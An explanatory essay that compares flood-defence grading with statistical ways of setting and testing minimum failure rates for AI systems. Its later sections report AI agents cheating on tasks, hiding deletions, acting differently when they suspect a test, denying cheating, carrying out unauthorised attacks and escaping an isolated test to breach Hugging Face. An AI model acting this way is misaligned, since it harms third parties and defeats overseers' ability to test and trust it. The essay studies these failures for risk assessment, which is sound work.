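The health service can hold its message sorter to a minimum standard only if it can find out how often the sorter fails. Similarly, flood managers need to know how likely a bank is to breach, but an inspector's condition grade is only indirect evidence of that.

### From a grade to the chance of a breach

Engineers use a fragility curve to show the probability that a flood defence will breach at each water level. The probability rises gradually, so a wall can fail below its design level or hold above it. Simm (2022), in *National and regional flood risk analysis approaches in the United Kingdom*, puts it at 5–10% for a typical defence at its design level. Simm's earlier slides, *Fragility Curves*, list 61 types of flood asset with a separate curve for each of the five condition grades, or 305 curves in all.

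To draw a defence's performance curve, engineers list the ways it could fail, such as water seeping underneath it or pouring over the top and eroding the back. They rarely know the exact strength of the soil, so they simulate each water level many times with different plausible values and count how often the load exceeds the strength. They change the inputs for a defence with a worse condition grade. *Improving defence performance curves using local knowledge* (Beever and Flikweert, 2019) reports that, for river embankments, engineers represented poorer condition by a shorter path for seeping water and weaker grass.

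Suppose the curves for one embankment gave these figures, which are invented:

| Highest water level in the year | Chance in any year | Chance of a breach at grade 2 | Chance of a breach at grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.5 m below the top | 90% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Within 0.5 m of the top | 9% | 2% | 10% |
| Over the top | 1% | 20% | 60% |

The yearly probability of a breach is about 1 in 260 at grade 2 and 1 in 63 at grade 4, so letting the bank decay by two grades makes a breach about four times as likely. These figures come from multiplying the chance of each water level by the chance of a breach at that level, then adding up the rows.

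The river matters at least as much as the grade, so two assets with the same grade can have very different chances of failure. If the water came within half a metre of the top in 40% of years and over it in another 10%, the same bank at grade 2 would have a 2.8% (1 in 36) chance of a breach each year, making it more likely to fail than the grade 4 bank beside the quieter river.

### Predicted and recorded breaches

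JBA Trust's *How well do flood defence models match reality?*, published in 2014, compared the curves with actual failures. For the 5,143 river embankments with the best data, the curves implied about 200 failures in an average year, or one embankment in 26. If the sample was representative, England and Wales should have had about 500 failures a year. Environment Agency records suggested there were 10 in the floods of summer 2012 and fewer than 10 in those of 2007.

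JBA Trust concluded that the models predicted roughly ten times as many failures as seem to have happened. The true gap is uncertain because nobody had recorded breaches consistently, and some banks probably failed in empty fields without being recorded. But about nine in ten breaches would have to be missing from the records to explain the whole difference.

An error of that size would matter a great deal in the Netherlands, where the law sets the standard as a probability and a factor of ten spans about two classes. Rongen, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, suspects a similar problem there. He thinks parts of the official assessment method are probably inaccurate, and warns that taking its results at face value would force major and probably uneconomic dike improvements throughout the country.

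The English comparison casts less doubt on condition grades than on the failure probabilities that engineers attached to them. If every curve is too high by the same factor, a grade 4 bank is still more likely to fail than a grade 2 bank in the same place. JBA Trust found that the models predicted substantially more failures when it assumed poorer condition, but that only shows how the models work. JBA Trust compared total numbers of failures, so it did not test whether the banks with poor grades were the ones that breached. Such a test would take a long time, with about ten failures recorded in a bad year.

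The Environment Agency replaced its curves from the early 2000s with a new set in 2014. Beever and Flikweert explain that engineers had originally assumed that grass had low resistance to erosion, as a cautious designer would, but now used realistic values. They also took better account of the height of walls and the slope of embankments. The new grass values should bring the predictions closer to the records. JBA Trust recommended repeating its comparison using the new curves.

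The new curves still describe typical assets. Even their "narrow" embankment is 7.5 metres wide at the top, and asset managers in the case studies had some that were considerably narrower. When specialists analysed defences on the Thames individually, some results differed greatly from the general curves. Beever and Flikweert therefore suggest adjusting a curve to reflect what has happened at the site. If a bank came through a flood undamaged, the manager would set its chance of a breach at that water level to 1%. The figure would be 50% if the flood damaged the bank and nobody repaired it, and 95% if the bank breached and crews rebuilt it without improvement. Beever and Flikweert also warn that managers might give whatever answers brought in the most money.

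### How well inspectors spot damage

The curves assume that the inspector has graded the asset correctly. In March 2020, 22 Dutch inspectors, mostly working in pairs, examined four stretches of dike along the river Waal and recorded burrows, loose blocks and other damage as they would on a normal spring inspection. *Accuracy of visual inspection of flood defences* (Klerk, Kanning and colleagues, 2021) compared their records with a reference inspection. Where the reference rated damage as "bad", the worst of four levels, 18% of inspectors agreed, 22% recorded it as less severe, and 60% did not record it.

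The 60% includes damage that inspectors noticed but chose not to record. Where a slope had many burrows, they often recorded only one or two, because they knew a crew would repair the whole stretch. If finding one example of each kind of damage on a stretch counts as success, individual inspectors found between about 45% and 100%. High water also kept them off the maintenance path on the stretch with stone blocks. Inspectors working alone found loose or missing blocks there 29% of the time, compared with 71% for pairs. The reference itself had missed three of the four loose blocks.

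Experience, age and training explained little of the variation between inspectors. Klerk and colleagues think the complexity of the guidelines is a more likely cause, since inspectors have to distinguish many overlapping types of damage. They recommend shorter lists and separate inspections for the most dangerous defects.

Inspectors vary in the overall grades they give as well as in the defects they spot. Klerk and colleagues cite an American test in which 49 inspectors rated highway bridges on a ten-point scale, and 68% of the ratings fell within one point of the reference. On the English scale, the consequences of failure usually change the target grade by one point or not at all, so a one-point error can matter as much as those consequences do. If an inspector gives grade 2 to a wall that deserves grade 3, a town that should have the stricter standard gets the ordinary one, and the shortfall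 does not appear in the records.

### From condition to asset health

The Environment Agency plans to measure asset health instead of condition, which could deal with some of these weaknesses. Under the UK government's *Flood and coastal erosion risk management funding policy* (2025), condition remained the official measure when a new investment programme started in April 2026, and the agency intends to make the change during the programme. The policy defines condition as the physical state of the asset but does not define asset health. To predict failure better, the new measure would have to include information that a visual grade leaves out, such as hidden weaknesses, the water levels the asset faces and how it performed in past floods.

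Changing the measure also makes progress harder to track. In June 2026 the environment minister Emma Hardy (2026) told parliament that 92.1% of high-consequence assets had been at or above their required condition when the government took office. Unless the agency reports both measures for a while when it switches to asset health, a better figure could mean that the defences had improved or only that the method had changed.

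### The miss rate the health service can allow

An AI system has no cracks to look at, but its operator often has more chances than a flood manager to see whether it works. A flood wall may face its design flood once in a century, while the message sorter handles 2,000 urgent messages a year. The health service can therefore set its minimum directly as a failure rate.

It first has to decide how much harm to tolerate. Suppose it chooses 0.1 serious harms a year, or one every ten years. Like the Dutch limit on the risk of death, this is a political or ethical choice that no calculation can settle. The rest is arithmetic:

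highest miss rate = tolerated harms per year ÷ (urgent messages per year × harms per miss)

When nurses read the routine queue, each urgent message the model misses causes an expected 0.005 serious harms. The limit is 0.1 ÷ (2,000 × 0.005) = 0.01, so the model may miss 1% of urgent messages, or 20 a year. Without the nurses, each miss causes an expected 0.05 serious harms, and the limit drops to 0.1%, or two messages a year. Like the second set of pumps in the flood scheme, the nurses' check justifies a looser minimum for the main system.

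### How many tests without a failure are enough

Suppose the health service tests the model on n urgent messages and it gets all of them right. This does not prove that it never misses one. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find an upper limit, testers look for the miss rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

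p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Srivastava gives the exact number of tests needed without a failure as 29 to show that the rate is below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

| Backup | Serious harms per miss | Highest miss rate | Urgent messages to test without a miss |
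|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses catch 90% of misses | 0.005 | 1% | 300 |
| Nurses catch 80% | 0.01 | 0.5% | 600 |
| No nurses | 0.05 | 0.1% | 3,000 |

If the nurses were removed, the test would need 3,000 urgent messages instead of 300. The health service receives about 38 urgent messages a week, so collecting them would take about a year and a half instead of eight weeks. Only one message in fifty is urgent, so somebody would have to go through about 150,000 messages to find the 3,000.

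The 95% describes the test rather than the model. A model that misses exactly 1% of urgent messages would still pass all 299 tests about one time in twenty. If the health service tried twenty such models, at least one would quite possibly pass by chance, and the service might buy it.

A test that permits no misses would also often fail a good model. A model that misses 0.5% of urgent messages, half the permitted rate, would pass a test of 300 urgent messages only about 22% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, a model would need a miss rate of about 1 in 2,850. The health service can make the test fairer by using more messages and permitting some misses. One miss in about 470 messages, or ten in about 1,700, supports the same limit of 1%. The model with a 0.5% miss rate would pass the 1,700-message test about three times in four.

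The testers have to fix the number of messages and permitted misses in advance. Otherwise they could keep adding messages after each miss and stop as soon as the total looked good enough. For this reason, Srivastava requires the threshold to be set before testing. He treats the claim as unresolved if the upper limit is above the threshold, even if the model made no mistakes.

### Where the assumptions break

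The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble actual use. Test cases that are nearly identical are not independent. Suppose a tester writes 60 messages about urgent symptoms and makes five versions of each by changing a name or a few words. If the model handles all five versions of a message in the same way, the 300 tests provide only as much evidence as 60, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 5% instead of 1%.

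The test messages must also have the same mix as the real ones. If the health service collected them all in summer, it would learn little about a winter when half the patients mention a cough. An overall limit can also hide a group the model serves badly. If only ten of the 300 messages were in Polish, ten correct answers would show only that the miss rate for Polish speakers was probably below 26%. The service would need 300 Polish messages to support the same 1% limit for Polish speakers.

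Clinicians decide which test messages are urgent, and they also make mistakes. If they wrongly label one urgent message in a hundred as routine, the test set of urgent messages leaves those out, and they are probably the ones a model would find hardest. A test against these labels cannot establish a miss rate of 0.1%, however many messages it includes. The Dutch dike test had the same problem with its reference inspection.

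A long record without failures also gives no evidence about conditions that never arose during the test. Testing the previous version 3,000 times would not reveal the faulty update that hides every urgent message for a week. The health service needs a separate safeguard against such events, for example an alarm that goes off when the number of urgent messages drops suddenly.

The service could meet the second assumption by running the model on live messages without acting on its labels. Nurses would still read every message in order of arrival, and the service would compare their decisions with the model's. The messages would be real and in the right proportions, but the nurses would not have a shortened queue, so the test would not show how they behave once they rely on the model.

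### A possible grading scale for AI

The English condition grades could have a rough counterpart based on tested failure rates. The scale below is only an illustration:

| Grade | Failure rate shown with 95% confidence | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 2 | Below 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 3 | Below 1% | 300 |
| 4 | Below 10% | 30 |
| 5 | 10% or more, or not tested | – |

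The message sorter would need grade 3 with the nurses and grade 2 without them. The grade depends on the amount of evidence as well as on how good the system is, unlike a flood inspector's grade. An excellent model with no failures in 50 tests would get grade 4. That seems right for a minimum standard, because the operator has to show that the system is good enough, but it would mislead anyone who used the grades to compare products.

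Each grade would apply to one kind of failure in one deployment, but published test results usually cover something broader. For example, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks through other software) cheat on ordinary work. Its December 2026 figures give the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them.

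*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported results ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Neon, a newer Google model, scored 8.0%. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

These differences are large enough to guide a choice between models. The health service can't get a miss rate from them, because none of the scenarios involves sorting messages, but the behaviour could matter in that task too. A model told to clear the queue within five minutes might do so by marking every message as routine.

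Gray Swan also ran each variant of a scenario five times. Repeated runs improve the estimate for that scenario but provide little evidence about others, so the number of scenarios limits how far the result generalises. If a model never cheated, and always behaved the same way in a given scenario, the runs would be equivalent to 25 independent trials, and the rate of cheating across similar tasks could still be as high as 11%.

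The unit of a published rate also needs checking, because a rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. Gray Swan estimates that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of getting past the safeguards of Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once. A rate per message is the right measure for the message sorter, because patients are not trying to defeat it.

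### Evidence from use and from development

Monitoring after release avoids the question of whether the test resembles real use, but people can only count the failures they notice. Suppose the nurses catch 18 of the messages the model missed in a year. If they catch 90% of all misses, the model missed 20 and two got past them, which is within the limit. If they catch only 60%, the model missed 30 and 12 got past them. Nobody can tell whether the limit was met until somebody measures the catch rate.

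Checking a random sample is of limited help because missed urgent messages are rare. At the permitted miss rate, about 20 of the 98,000 messages in the routine queue would be urgent, so a clinician who reread 1,000 messages would find 0.2 urgent ones on average. Planting fictional urgent messages in the queue gives a usable estimate of the catch rate with far less reading.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, kept by the independent AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Nobody knows how many tasks agents performed across the industry in the same period, so the list can't be used to calculate a failure rate. In 25 of the cases, the agent both went beyond its task and took steps to hide what it was doing, which suggests that other cases remain undiscovered. The list is more useful for finding kinds of failure to test for.

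When tests cannot run long enough, an assessor can look at how carefully the developer worked. Aviation regulators do this with software levels, since showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure. This approach works poorly for large AI models, because a programmer can trace each line of aircraft software to a requirement, but nobody can do this for the billions of numbers inside a language model. An assessor can still review the developer's tests, safeguards, monitoring and reasoning.

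In such a review, an assessor might judge that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because its safeguards are good, or only because it is not yet capable enough to do that much harm.

A flood engineer might conclude that a flood bank will probably survive the year because the river is low. That may be correct, but it isn't evidence that the bank is strong, and it no longer holds once the river rises. Similarly, judging an AI system safe because the model has limited abilities provides little evidence about its safeguards, and a more capable model would need a new assessment.

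Srivastava's method ranks evidence by how independent its source is, from the team that built the system to an outside party with no commercial interest in the result. Under this method, the builders' evidence alone is not enough where the consequences of failure are high.

### When a model suspects a test

Inspecting a dike does not change its condition, but a language model responds to everything in its input, which can include signs that the situation is artificial. If the model behaves better when it detects such signs, its behaviour in tests no longer represents its behaviour in use.

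Suppose a model recognised nine out of ten tests as tests, behaved perfectly in those and showed its ordinary behaviour only in the rest. Only 30 of 300 clean tests would then be evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 10% instead of 1%. Evaluators could not tell from the clean tests alone whether this had happened.

The problem is worse when evaluators test for deliberate misbehaviour, such as sabotage or deception, because they have to build a situation that tempts the model, and such situations often look contrived. By contrast, a patient's real message about chest pain looks the same in a test as in use. The health service can therefore have more confidence in a grade for missed messages than in a grade for deliberate misbehaviour, even if both are based on the same number of tests.

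Records of what a model did, such as the commands it ran, are better evidence of its conduct than its own answers. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

### When an update changes the model

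A grade also has to remain valid until the next inspection. Flood managers plan on the assumption that assets deteriorate slowly. In *Flood protection approach draws on statistical method from medicine*, HR Wallingford describes estimating how long assets take to drop from one grade to the next. Its team used more than 240,000 inspection records covering over 20 years, and a method that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive.

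Some damage happens much faster. *Risk-based maintenance and inspection of riverine flood defence systems* points out that sudden events, such as animals digging, cause much of the damage to the outer layer of dikes, so a dike can already be in poor condition when a storm begins. During the Dutch inspection test, a new burrow appeared within three days. But a burrow weakens only one stretch of one dike, and if crews find it, they can repair it before the next high water.

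A developer can replace an AI model overnight with a new version that is more capable overall but worse in some respects, including safety. The AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models in simulated cybersecurity tests before release. The testers had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, so the result describes the model and not the product that customers use.

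The health service could respond to every change by testing everything again, but this would be expensive and often unnecessary. Srivastava proposes recording which parts of the system each piece of evidence depends on, and how heavily. The size of a change then determines what happens to the evidence:

| How much the evidence depends on the changed part | Very small change | Minor change | Major change |
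|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Test again | No longer valid |
| To some extent | No effect | Review | Test again |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

The miss rate depends critically on the model, so a new model would cancel the sorter's grade until the sorter passed the test again. The nurses' catch rate depends on the model to some extent, because a new model may miss different messages, so the service would have to measure that rate again. New colours on the nurses' screens would have little effect on either rate. Nobody has validated these suggested defaults, and Srivastava notes that they do not deal with many very small changes adding up to a large one.

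Retesting the model is easier when nurses act as a backup. If the developer released a new version every three months, the service could collect 300 new urgent messages for each one within about eight weeks. Without the nurses it would need 3,000, and the developer would release about six more versions before the test was finished. The service would have to test each version on a stored set of old messages instead, which takes minutes.

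Stored messages become less useful for testing each time they are reused. If staff adjust the model's instructions after each failed attempt until it passes, they fit the system to those messages, and the final result no longer shows how it would handle new ones. The health service could reserve part of the set for the final test and add recent messages every month. If the supplier lets customers stay on the old version until their tests are complete, the service could also test an update before adopting it. If a supplier changes the model without notice, the service may be relying on test results from a version it no longer uses.

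## Whether failure consequences can be measured for general-purpose models

The health service could calculate a miss rate for its message sorter because it knew what the model was for, who relied on it and what usually followed a mistake. The company that supplies the model knows these things about few of its customers. Anyone setting a minimum standard for the model itself would have to estimate the consequences of failure without this information.

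A flood engineer can start from a breach at a known place and a map of the land behind it. A general-purpose model has no fixed function, so what counts as a failure depends on how it is used. An invented court case is fine in a novel but disastrous in a legal brief. The number of people exposed to a model's failures can also grow by millions in a few weeks. The model has no clear boundary either, because its outputs feed into other software, and anyone can copy and alter it if its developer publishes the weights (the numbers it learned in training).

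Some harms also depend on what hostile users decide to do. A model that writes a convincing fraudulent email has done what the user asked. The harm depends on how many criminals make such requests, whom they target and how well the victims defend themselves. Criminals also change their methods when a developer blocks one.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, explains that nobody can specify in advance all the ways an advanced AI model might fail in open-ended surroundings. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, concludes that a model considered in isolation has no single risk value. A rough estimate might still be good enough to choose a class, and people have tried several ways to make one.

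### Adding up harm over observed uses

The most direct method is to look at what people do with a model. The developer samples conversations, sorts them by purpose with software, and multiplies each category's share by total use. An assessor would then multiply the use in each category by the harm per use and add up the results.

The first step is to estimate exposure, which requires figures on how people use a model. Researchers at OpenAI and Harvard produced such figures in September 2025 from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, which software had labelled so that no researcher had to read them. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. About 5.7% of messages, or around a billion a week, concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care, but this category combines questions about chest pain with questions about shampoo.

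OpenAI came closer to measuring harm in October 2025, when it estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. The company warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the numbers considerably. If its software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms.

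Even an accurate count would measure exposure, not harm. In the United States about 1.5% of adults make a suicide plan in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people at risk. ChatGPT may have made some of them worse and persuaded others to get help. OpenAI tested its models' replies on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and judged that 91% of the newest model's answers met its standards, up from 77% for the version before. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would not show how many people a week got a bad answer, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. A bad answer also doesn't always lead to harm.

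The September study covered personal accounts and left out companies that build products on OpenAI's models, the customers most likely to have a model control equipment such as a sluice gate. Business use can differ greatly from personal use. Anthropic reported the same month that customers mostly handed whole tasks to the model in 77% of the business use it sampled through its programming interface, compared with about half of the use in its chat app. Developers also can't observe copies of a model that run on other people's computers, or any use before release. Usage data are therefore better for correcting a model's class later than for choosing it before release.

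### Scenario models with expert estimates

A scenario model can be ready before release. It starts with a particular harm, breaks the path to it into steps and asks experts how much an AI model would change each step. The most detailed published example is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to spying by states, and estimated the damage from each as:

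damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Modest increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in damage. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly damage is $20 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts to 25 and the success rate to 7%, the damage more than doubles to $42 million, although no factor rises by more than 40%.

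Murray and colleagues first used case studies, reports on real attackers and expert review to estimate the damage without AI. They then linked an AI model's abilities to each factor using two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which are standard sets of hacking problems of varying difficulty. Experts estimated what each factor would become if criminals had a model that could solve every problem up to a given level of difficulty, and a computer simulation combined their estimates and uncertainty.

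This takes a lot of expert time. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Each had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then complete a second round after a group discussion. For the other scenarios, the team prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible values.

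The results suggested that the best AI of late 2025 increased the damage in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, ransomware against large firms and state espionage, the estimated damage fell. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in the method, in which the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so pulled down the average.

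Human and simulated experts both gave estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences could make the human experts' estimate of the increase in damage more than ten times the simulated one. The human experts' estimates also varied widely, and one expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that other experts could identify the ones they dispute.

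In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) extended the method to compare ways of releasing a model. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's April 2026 Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year. To bring the added cost below $1 billion a year, restrictions would have to cut the model's effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

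The $67.9 billion estimate rests mostly on assumptions. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the success rates, attack volumes and effects of restrictions themselves. About 73% of the total comes from simple crimes such as email fraud, where defenders also use AI, but the estimate does not account for that defensive use. The team relies on only one result, that the added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion a year wherever the true cost of cybercrime lies in its estimated range. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because even at the bottom of the range it requires only that public access to the AI model adds more than 1% to the cost of cybercrime.

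The total also differs from the harm used to set a consequence class, which is the harm from a single failure. California's threshold is $1 billion in one incident, whereas most of the $67.9 billion would come from a very large number of small frauds. A flood manager would not put a thousand small ponds in the same class as one large reservoir, even if the yearly damage were equal.

When Anterola and colleagues tried the same steps for biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any numerical estimate. Records of past harm are even scarcer for loss of human control over a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the lack of relevant historical data as an obstacle to measuring that risk, and adds that such risks may involve a set of related scenarios that interact, with no single one dominating.

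Every scenario model leaves out the scenarios that nobody thought of or had time to build. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe therefore regarded many current models as lower bounds on the total risk. Most models also treat their factors as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45, so estimating every relationship soon becomes impractical.

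The benchmarks also become less useful as models near the maximum score, because the scores can no longer show how much more dangerous the next model is. By July 2026 the best models solved about 93% of Cybench, and Anterola and colleagues rejected it as an indicator for that reason.

### Incidents, legal claims and insured losses

An assessor can avoid these guesses about what might happen by collecting records of real harm, grouping them by type and severity, and looking for patterns. Vei and colleagues did this with a public repository of AI incidents, ranking types of harm by how strongly their cases were concentrated at particular levels of severity. Political and physical harms ranked as the most urgent, and the ranking stayed stable when the team changed the order of the severity levels or added errors to the labels.

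That ranking helps decide which types of harm deserve attention, but it doesn't rank AI models. The records are also sparse. The AI Incident Database added 233 incidents in 2024, a year in which hundreds of millions of people used chatbots. Incident reports often leave out which model was involved, and Jackson and colleagues note that the portals that track software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI helped to exploit them. Measuring what AI adds will also become harder, because attacks carried out without AI are becoming too rare to provide much of a comparison.

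Legal claims put a monetary value on some harms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 after its chatbot gave wrong information about refunds. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The second payment was far larger, but it did not arise from a model failure. Its size reflects the number of books and the damages that copyright law allows. Where the law offers no remedy, a serious harm may lead to no payment.

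Insurers have a strong incentive to estimate the consequences of failure accurately because they lose money if they underestimate them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, gives the basic calculation of expected loss as severity × probability × usage. Suppose a company's chatbot handles a million conversations a year, one in 100,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $20,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, and the insurer would charge more than that to cover its costs and the chance of a bad year.

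Insurers normally estimate the probability of a loss from tables of past losses across an industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that such tables would mislead for AI because they would quickly go out of date, and because two systems built on the same model can fail in very different ways depending on their instructions, data and safeguards. It recommends testing each system and measuring its use directly, for example by counting its calls to the model, much as some car insurers record how people drive. An insurer who followed this advice would set a premium for each deployment, since knowing which model it uses would not be enough.

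Since 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London have sold some cover of this kind through a company called Armilla. The policies can pay out when a chatbot's performance drops well below the level measured at the start. Many other insurers have moved to exclude AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted one that covers almost any use of AI. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million at one company but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. American bank regulators were similarly cautious. Srivastava points out that their revised guidance of April 2026 on managing model risk leaves out generative and agentic AI.

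An insurance exclusion is evidence that the insurer doubts it can price a risk, but not that the risk is large. Insurance data also cover only insured losses, which leaves out most harm to the public, and a newly released model has no claims history.

### Capability tests as a stand-in for severity

Developers can test what a model can do before they release it, which explains why their own policies rely on capability thresholds. The tester chooses a task that resembles a harmful act, fixes the tools and the computing budget, runs the model several times and compares the success rate with a threshold. Developers implicitly assume that a more capable model could do more harm.

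The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over. Anterola and colleagues compile results for successive models. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average, though with a smaller computing budget than the later models. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, managed 16 but never finished the attack. Two months later, GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

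Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards as soon as a model can complete the attack at all, which no model had done before 2026. This avoids arguing over whether the threshold should be 5% or 20%. Ranking the models that can complete the attack would require more trials. Two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%, so these results do not firmly establish that Mythos Preview was the better attacker. Results also depend on the computing budget, and some models made up to 59% more progress when testers gave them ten times as much.

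In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate and doesn't measure the probability or size of harm. Two models with the same score can have very different effects if anyone can use one but only staff at a few banks can use the other. The same ability may also help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. And a test of hacking ability doesn't measure the risk of bad medical advice, where a less capable model may do more harm than a more capable one.

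Harm from misuse tends to rise with a model's ability, but harm from ordinary errors may well fall as ability rises, and it depends on how much people rely on the model. Capability tests are therefore a reasonable stand-in for severity only when the harm requires unusual skill.

### The Hugging Face break-in

ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* describes an internal OpenAI test in July 2026 of how well its models could hack. The test took place in an isolated environment, with the models made less likely to refuse such work. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, exposing internal datasets and users' credentials. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

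The known harm falls well short of the mass deaths that developers' policies are meant to prevent. But a sensible class for this test beforehand would have been one for systems that can seriously harm organisations with no part in the test. The four methods would probably have done as follows:

| Method | What it would have shown beforehand | Would it have led to the right class? |
|---|---|---|
| Observed uses | The model mainly responsible had no customers | No |
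| Scenario models | The published cyber scenarios began with a human attacker | Probably not |
| Incidents, claims and insurance | Little in public records; some warning signs inside OpenAI | Only with the company's own records, if at all |
| Capability tests | Leading models could complete simulated attacks on company networks | Yes for the model, but less clearly for the test |

Counting uses would have failed to capture the consequences of the Hugging Face breach, because a model without customers has almost no exposure by this method. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the main driver of the intrusion was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

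The scenario models would have included many of the right steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, but with the wrong attacker. Murray and colleagues modelled criminals and states that use AI. In a paper dated 20 July, the same month as the break-in, Anterola and colleagues likewise considered misuse by people, and found internal use to be the only form of release clearly within an acceptable range of harm. Their estimate may still be right for misuse, but anyone who had taken it as the total harm from internal use would have chosen too low a class. Modellers could add a scenario in which the agents themselves attack, though before July they would have had little evidence for estimating its probability.

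OpenAI's own records might have helped, since the company saw warning signs weeks earlier. No insurer or public database would have had those records. Near misses inside a company are perhaps the most useful incident data, but an outside assessor can use them only if the company shares them.

Capability tests give the best result in this case. By April, results on the simulated company network had already shown that leading models could carry out a full attack, and OpenAI had classed GPT-5.5 as having High capability in cybersecurity. A class based on those results would have been strict enough. However, developers mostly apply safeguards when they release a model, and here the harm came from testing its capability. One case also proves little about the method in general, because a test that puts every model skilled at hacking in the top class will be right whenever one of them does harm,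 but will never show how many would have done none.

A deployment assessment might have done just as well. An assessor who treated the test as a deployment would have listed agents with hacking tools and fewer refusals, and asked what they could reach if the isolation failed. Srivastava's rule is that safeguards don't count at this stage, so the isolation would not have lowered the class. But this would have worked only if OpenAI had seen its own test as a deployment that needed a grade.

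### Grading only deployments

The Hugging Face case gives some support to the view that nobody should try to grade models at all. Srivastava, who assesses whole deployments instead, gives the example of an agent that pays refunds. A test may show that the agent completes its tasks well but not that it can overpay. Whether it can overpay depends on a check in the company's payment software, outside the model.

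The best argument for this position is that it assigns the estimate to those who have the relevant facts. The company that pays refunds knows how much money is at stake and can set a hard limit. If the agent may pay at most £50 per refund and the software stops after 1,000 refunds a day, the direct loss cannot exceed £50,000 a day, whatever the model does. A study of the model alone could not establish such a limit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly suggests that insurers test each system separately.

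The main difficulty is misuse, because a criminal who runs a copy of a published model will not assess the consequences and submit them to a regulator. The copy may also lack the developer's safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one published model for less than $200 of computing. If only deployments can be graded, the most dangerous ones will have no grade, and it is too late to add a requirement to the model once its weights are public.

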